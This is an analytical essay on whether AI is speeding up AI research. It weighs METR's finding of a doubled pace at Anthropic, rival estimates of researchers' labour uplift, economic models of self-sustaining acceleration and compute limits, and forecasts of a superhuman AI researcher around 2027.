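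Anthropic had suggested that doubling overall progress would take a far larger productivity uplift. When it announced Mythos Preview in April, it reported a fourfold uplift among its staff and said that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which taken literally means an uplift of 40. Greenblatt was very sceptical. His formula gives more than a fivefold acceleration at 40, although he trusted it only for increases below about 30. He allowed that Anthropic might have meant something vaguer, that its staff would have to answer 40 when surveyed. Greenblatt also underestimated how fast things would move. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected an overall speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

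### Asking researchers and counting code

Cotra noted that her figure of 10 fitted "surprisingly well" with Anthropic employees' own estimates. In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees used emoji to report how much the latest model sped up their work, and by October 2026 their answer had reached 12. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. The programmers in its 2025 trial had, after all, been wrong about even the direction of AI's effect on their speed. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

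An accurate answer to such a question can also mislead. Someone who spends the week on jobs suited to AI might need ten times as long to redo that work by hand, but without AI they would have skipped many of those jobs and done something more useful. Greenblatt therefore preferred to ask how much faster everyone at the company would have to work, with no AI at all, to be as productive as they are now. That is the labour uplift to use in the formulas, and it is usually smaller than the speedup on the work people did with AI.

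Karthik Tadepalli endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he calculated that if a labour uplift of 7, well below Cotra's figure, were real, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers or lose 91% of its experimental compute than give up its best models. He doubted that the researchers would agree. He also suspected that asking for a multiple leads people to give high estimates, because few people who say they are 12 times as productive would say they are 1,100% more productive.

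OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question for *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model. He calculated that this implies a labour uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%. The comparison isn't quite fair to Cotra, because GPT-5.2 was already a useful coding assistant and the survey left out whatever it had contributed. The answers also came from a different company. Tadepalli expected the true uplift to be higher than 1.3, but not by much.

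Thomas Kwa of METR estimated the labour uplift from the amount of code produced rather than from opinions. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI does not help with the other half. In the simplest economic model, the labour uplift is then the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

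The uplift is between 2.7 and 3.1 whether coding is a poor or a good substitute for other research work. If it is a poor substitute, extra code is of little use, so people would write eight times as much only if AI had made coding perhaps 23 times faster, which would leave them plenty of time for everything else. If it is a good substitute, people spend nearly all their time coding, and a fourfold speedup per hour is enough to explain the eightfold increase.

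A bigger problem is that a line of code may be less valuable than it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's colleagues also build things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool for drawing the links between a project's tasks. Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5, though others at METR disagreed. Under Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.5 makes overall progress about 1.4 times as fast, well short of a doubling.

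| Estimate | Labour uplift | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff survey, March 2026 | 4 | Researchers' own reports |
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | 1.55 | His best guess |
| Kwa, for spring 2026 | About 2.5 | The increase in code |
| Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | 12 | Emoji replies |
| Cotra, November 2026 | About 10 | METR's doubling, worked backwards |
| Tadepalli, November 2026 | 1.3, compared with GPT-5.2 | OpenAI researchers' trade-offs |

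Some of this spread reflects real change, since Anthropic's models improved a good deal between March and October. But the staff survey and Greenblatt's guess differ by a factor of more than two, even though both concern the same company in the same spring. Cotra's 10 and the polls' 12 are close, but this is weak confirmation because the polls were emoji votes and Cotra's figure would change several-fold with a different exponent.

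### More chips for experiments

Cotra also assumes that experimental compute stayed on trend. Tadepalli noticed that METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experimental compute, where he thought it extremely likely. A company whose researchers produce more ideas and more code has good reason to give them more chips for testing. If Anthropic had doubled its experimental compute relative to trend, Greenblatt's formula would give a 1.24-fold acceleration from that alone. The labour uplift needed to double progress would fall from 5.3 to about 3, and Cotra's range of 4 to 9 would halve.

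In a later post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli estimated that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% once the extra compute is counted separately. How much this weakens METR's 80% depends on what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, one could fairly credit AI with both the productivity and the chips, since Anthropic would have had neither without it. The separation matters more for predicting whether progress will keep accelerating, because AI can write more code next year without new data centres but can't run more experiments without them.

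Public data can't establish how fast experimental compute grew. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, covers how the company allocates compute at one point in time, so it doesn't show growth over several years. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway.

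Tadepalli's other evidence was Google DeepMind's progress. He and many others had written it off as a leading developer, partly because they believed OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models to help with their research. But by November 2026, its new Gemini models were doing very well on benchmarks. If AI assistance largely determined the pace of progress, a company with weaker assistants should have fallen further behind. He conceded that DeepMind's unreleased models might still be worse than its competitors'.

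### What the evidence says about the 2023 post

Cotra assumed in 2023 that delegation speeds up AI research as a whole, and the evidence for this is now much better than her anecdotes. Even the estimates least favourable to her, such as METR's 1.1 and Tadepalli's 10–12%, imply some speedup. Anthropic's code output suggests that the help grew with each generation of models, as she predicted. By Kwa's figures, output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

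The acceleration also came before full automation, as Cotra had predicted. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) similarly reported that OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, while people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI expected overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures of activity.

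The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. METR's doubling applies to one company and to tasks a machine can grade, and progress on messier work may have sped up less. METR also didn't publish separate figures for each stage of training a model, so outsiders can't tell whether AI is speeding up the choice of experiments or mostly the programming around them.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a way to find out how much AI is speeding up AI research. O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs by the tasks they involve, and economists use it to study automation. Its entry for computer research scientists is too vague, since the first task listed is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch therefore drew up its own list of more than sixty tasks in six categories, which follow the cycle of research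 at a leading AI company. One group of tasks covers monitoring a training run, catching faults as they appear and recovering from them.

Epoch rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the work, but a person does most of it and reviews everything. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves the result. Repeating the ratings would show how automation spreads and which parts of the job don't change as benchmark scores rise. Companies could also survey their researchers about how much AI helps with each task, or sort their records of AI use by task. Either would be more informative than a single emoji for the whole job.

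Epoch admits that the ratings are subjective, and nobody knows which tasks AI must take over before an intelligence explosion could start. AIs might not need to do some of them, such as writing memos to one another, and they might do research in ways that no list of human tasks would capture.

Anthropic has since published a comparable measure. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that, according to the company, its Claude models led about a quarter of its AI research and development in September 2026. A share of the work doesn't translate directly into speed, however. Greenblatt has pointed out that AIs could do 90% of the work and still be far less useful than a tenfold labour uplift, because people might spend much of their time working out what to ask for and checking the results.

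## Whether the speed-up can feed on itself

The second half of Cotra's 2023 argument holds only if each round of improvement makes the next one faster. A company whose pace of progress has doubled may have received just one large boost, and even full automation doesn't guarantee continued acceleration. I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) replied in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it may not follow if new ideas get harder to find at a fast enough rate, or if research has to wait for something AI can't supply. They defined self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs.

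Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave a simple example of automated research slowing down in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, two AIs need three months to write the next six papers, and four AIs need four and a half months to write the eighteen after that. Progress slows even though no people are involved and the workforce doubles every round. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers, the rounds shorten from 2 months to 1.5 and then to just over 1. Mathematically, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months, though physical limits would stop the growth first.

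### When progress accelerates by itself

Cunningham and colleagues began with a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

new improvements = L^λ × A^(1−β).

Here L is research labour, A is current algorithmic efficiency, and "new improvements" means how much A rises in a given time. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and is below 1 if researchers get in one another's way. The exponent β measures how fast improvements become harder to find.

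An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input changes by 1% and the others stay fixed. The exponents in this equation are elasticities, so the direct effect of current efficiency on new improvements has an elasticity of 1 − β. Economists have found this elasticity to be well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, which is why steady growth there has required more and more researchers.

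AI adds a second path, in which better algorithms make models more capable and more capable models do more research. The strength of this path is the product of the elasticities along it. If 1% more efficiency raises capability by 2%, and 1% more capability raises research output by 0.4%, the strength is 2 × 0.4, or 0.8. Progress accelerates by itself only if the strengths of the two paths sum to more than 1. If the sum is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate, and if it is less than 1, that rate falls over time.

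Suppose that AI does all the research and that research labour grows in proportion to A, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Let λ be 1 and the first doubling of A take 6 months. The second path then has a strength of 1, and each doubling takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the one before.

| β | Sum of the two paths | Second doubling | Third doubling | Ten doublings in all |
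|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 5.2 months | 4.5 months | Just under 3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 0.75 | 7.1 months | 8.5 months | Just over 12 years |

All three rows describe fully automated research. With a fixed number of human researchers and no AI, the second path would not exist, and each doubling would take 74% longer than the last even at a β of 0.8.

The strengths can also change over time. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute to almost nothing reduces the total by about half, and then progress stops until someone improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making models run faster, and less with designing new architectures. Some of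 those easier targets leave little room for improvement, since code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best become twice as fast.

### Two estimates of the loop's strength

Eth and Davidson summarised diminishing returns with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. In the equation above, r is λ divided by β, so r is 1.25 in the first row of the table and 0.8 in the last. If AI does all the research, an r above 1 produces an explosion.

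Eth and Davidson estimated r mainly from Epoch AI studies that compared the growth in algorithms' efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers. For image recognition, the central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. It was 0.8 for computer chess and 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing systems learn from data. Eth and Davidson then raised the estimate because these studies left out improvements made after the main training run and most gains in new capabilities. Accounting for each omission might double r, which gave them a range of about 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because the number of chips had also been growing and might explain some of the progress. They concluded that an explosion on fixed hardware was "at least decently likely". Their adjustments to the measured 1.4, both up and down, were judgements as large as the value they were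 trying to estimate.

Progress could be very fast even without an explosion. If the first doubling after full automation took a month and r were 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in just under a year before slowing down.

Cunningham and colleagues studied the loop as it stood in 2026, when AI did only part of the research. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort, measured by staff and chips, had each roughly tripled every year, so they took r, the return to research, to be 1. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Comparing models' scores with their training compute suggests that tripling efficiency adds about seven points. They calculated that the acceleration sustains itself only if each one-point gain raises research productivity by at least 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, two successive Anthropic models.

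Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct data on how much each point raises productivity, so they made a rough calculation. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Studies at that time had not clearly shown any benefit from AI, but by spring 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, whereas meeting the threshold would have required more than a ninefold gain over the same 16 points. They thought the fourfold figure was very probably too high, and it measures only labour uplift.

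Cotra's tenfold labour uplift wouldn't change this result by itself. On her assumption that labour and experimental compute matter equally, it makes research about 3.2 times as fast, which is 7.5% a point if spread over the same 16 points. But the condition depends on how much the latest point adds, which an average over a year and a half doesn't show. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. According to Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's research in February and about a quarter by late summer.

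The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, rather than threefold, when all stages of development are counted. If that is right and nothing else changes, the threshold drops to about 7% and the loop may already be sustaining itself. If research effort has recently grown much faster than threefold, which OpenAI's figure suggests is possible, the threshold rises.

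The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A return to research of 1 is in the middle of Forethought's range for fixed hardware. Eth and Davidson assumed full automation, so in their model the research workforce grows one for one with efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues instead tried to measure a workforce still mostly limited by people. By their figures, the loop in 2026 had about 60% of the strength it needed. Naam thought it would have to become 5 to 10 times stronger.

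### How chips could cap the loop

In the illustration above, AI researchers multiplied without running short of chips for their experiments. Suppose instead that research speed follows Greenblatt's formula and experimental compute stays fixed. The strength of the second path then falls to 0.55, the exponent on labour. With β still at 0.8, the sum falls from 1.2 to 0.75, and the next two doublings take 7.1 and 8.5 months, as in the slowest row of the table.

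In Greenblatt's formula, extra labour always helps a little. But if ideas and experiments can't replace each other at all, then past some point another million AI researchers add nothing. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried in 2025 to measure how far one can replace the other, using changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive. Companies also can't free many chips for experiments by training fewer models for release. By one estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 already went to experiments and other runs that didn't produce a released model.

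Forethought's main answer is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If the same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, both inputs double and the sum goes back up to 1.2. AI researchers could also catch bugs before a run starts, stop uninformative runs early, and work on methods that need little compute, such as prompting. They could test ideas on small models and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

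Whether the speed-up can feed on itself depends on how well small experiments predict what works on large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If many of the best ideas work only on big models, each generation needs bigger experiments, and progress on a fixed stock of chips eventually stops. Eth and Davidson accept that researchers may have been picking the easy ideas at each new scale, and that returns could diminish much faster once the scale stops growing.

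Training time is another possible limit, because a large run can take months no matter how many AI researchers there are. Eth and Davidson pointed out that a developer could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain could cut a run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for a more powerful model. They expected training time to delay an explosion more than prevent it.

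In practice the number of chips won't stay fixed. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a second feedback loop. With it, a speed-up that would die out on fixed hardware could cross the threshold, but this second loop is limited by how quickly companies can raise money and build. Local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Tadepalli sees the dependence on chips as a reason for regulators to restrict the compute that companies use for research.

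Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most direct evidence on the question, but the analysis behind it is redacted, and METR thought much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

### The data that would help

Cunningham and colleagues think that estimating the condition, and projecting when it might pass 1, is arguably the most important empirical work on the subject. The biggest gaps are in numbers that only the companies have. They would like to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside each company, what share of technical advances AI produces, and how research spending divides among people, data, experiments and running AI researchers. A company trying to get the most from its budget spends more on the inputs that add more, so researchers can infer the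 elasticities from the spending shares. They found almost no public data on the cost of running AI researchers.

A company could test whether the supply of chips will limit the feedback loop by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and comparing their progress. This would be expensive, but a cheaper version could use AI labour in place of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the number of researchers would achieve little without more compute, adding many AI researchers would probably achieve little as well.

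### The forecasts for 2027

None of this data was public in November 2026, when Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if acceleration compounds. She thought it reasonable to assume by default that researchers who now do a year's work in a month will speed up further as models improve. In April, her median forecast for parity in AI research had been early 2030.

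The condition in her claim matters because a loop too weak to explode can still double the pace of progress. If β is 0.8 and human labour keeps growing at its old rate, adding an AI path with a strength of 0.4 brings the sum to only 0.6. The pace still doubles in the long run, then stays at the new level. One year of faster progress at one company isn't enough to distinguish this from the early part of an explosion.

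In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, went further than Cotra. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

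The biggest reason for the change was METR's report, from which they calculated that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. They then estimated the date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in models' research taste, meaning their judgement about what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
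| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their existing model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

The straight-line method assumes no further acceleration from automation and still gives 2027 for automated research. A reader can therefore take that forecast seriously while doubting that the feedback loop will explode. The loop matters much more for what happens after research is automated.

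The agreement between the methods is weaker support than it looks, because most of them extrapolate from a short stretch of Anthropic data. The February date also moves later if the model's runs must match a speedup of 1.2 in May as well. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the existing model's probability of a speedup of at least 1.7 by November had been below 4%, and Lifland and colleagues couldn't confidently explain why it was wrong. If Tadepalli is right that extra compute explains more than half of the acceleration, the speedup due to AI is at most 1.5, and the runs that match it would be slower.

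### From AI research to everything else

Tadepalli's more basic objection is that faster AI research isn't evidence that AI will master other kinds of work. METR measured progress towards automating AI research. Most people who expect superintelligence to take a long time dispute the step from there to mastering other work, often for reasons like Narayanan's. METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible, though he says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position.

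Cunningham and colleagues make the same distinction in their model, between narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, and broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones appear in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, so algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while each further gain adds less than the last to what AI can do elsewhere. AI might then solve old puzzles in mathematics and find new materials through computational chemistry, while progress in messier fields stays slow. They think this is more likely in the near term than acceleration in all fields.

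Patel argues the opposite. He expects automated research to fit so much progress into one year that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He thinks AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does, because developers mainly care whether a method works and rarely need a new theory to explain it. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher he knows, argues that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier. Many researchers had already recognised the value of attention, its central mechanism. Persistent systems that connect known ideas might find many more such improvements. Patel also points out that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem while showing little sign of being able to ask deep new questions.

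His examples support the automation of AI research better than they support the step beyond it, because both fields offer quick, clear tests of success. That step would need a discovery that lets models learn unfamiliar work from little experience. Cunningham and colleagues accept that a narrow system optimizing for benchmark scores might find one, such as an algorithm that learns efficiently while people are using it, and that narrow progress could then quickly become broad.

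Near-term results may not settle this question. On Patel's podcast, Erdil predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and Erdil expects it much later, but success at games and laundry would fit both forecasts.
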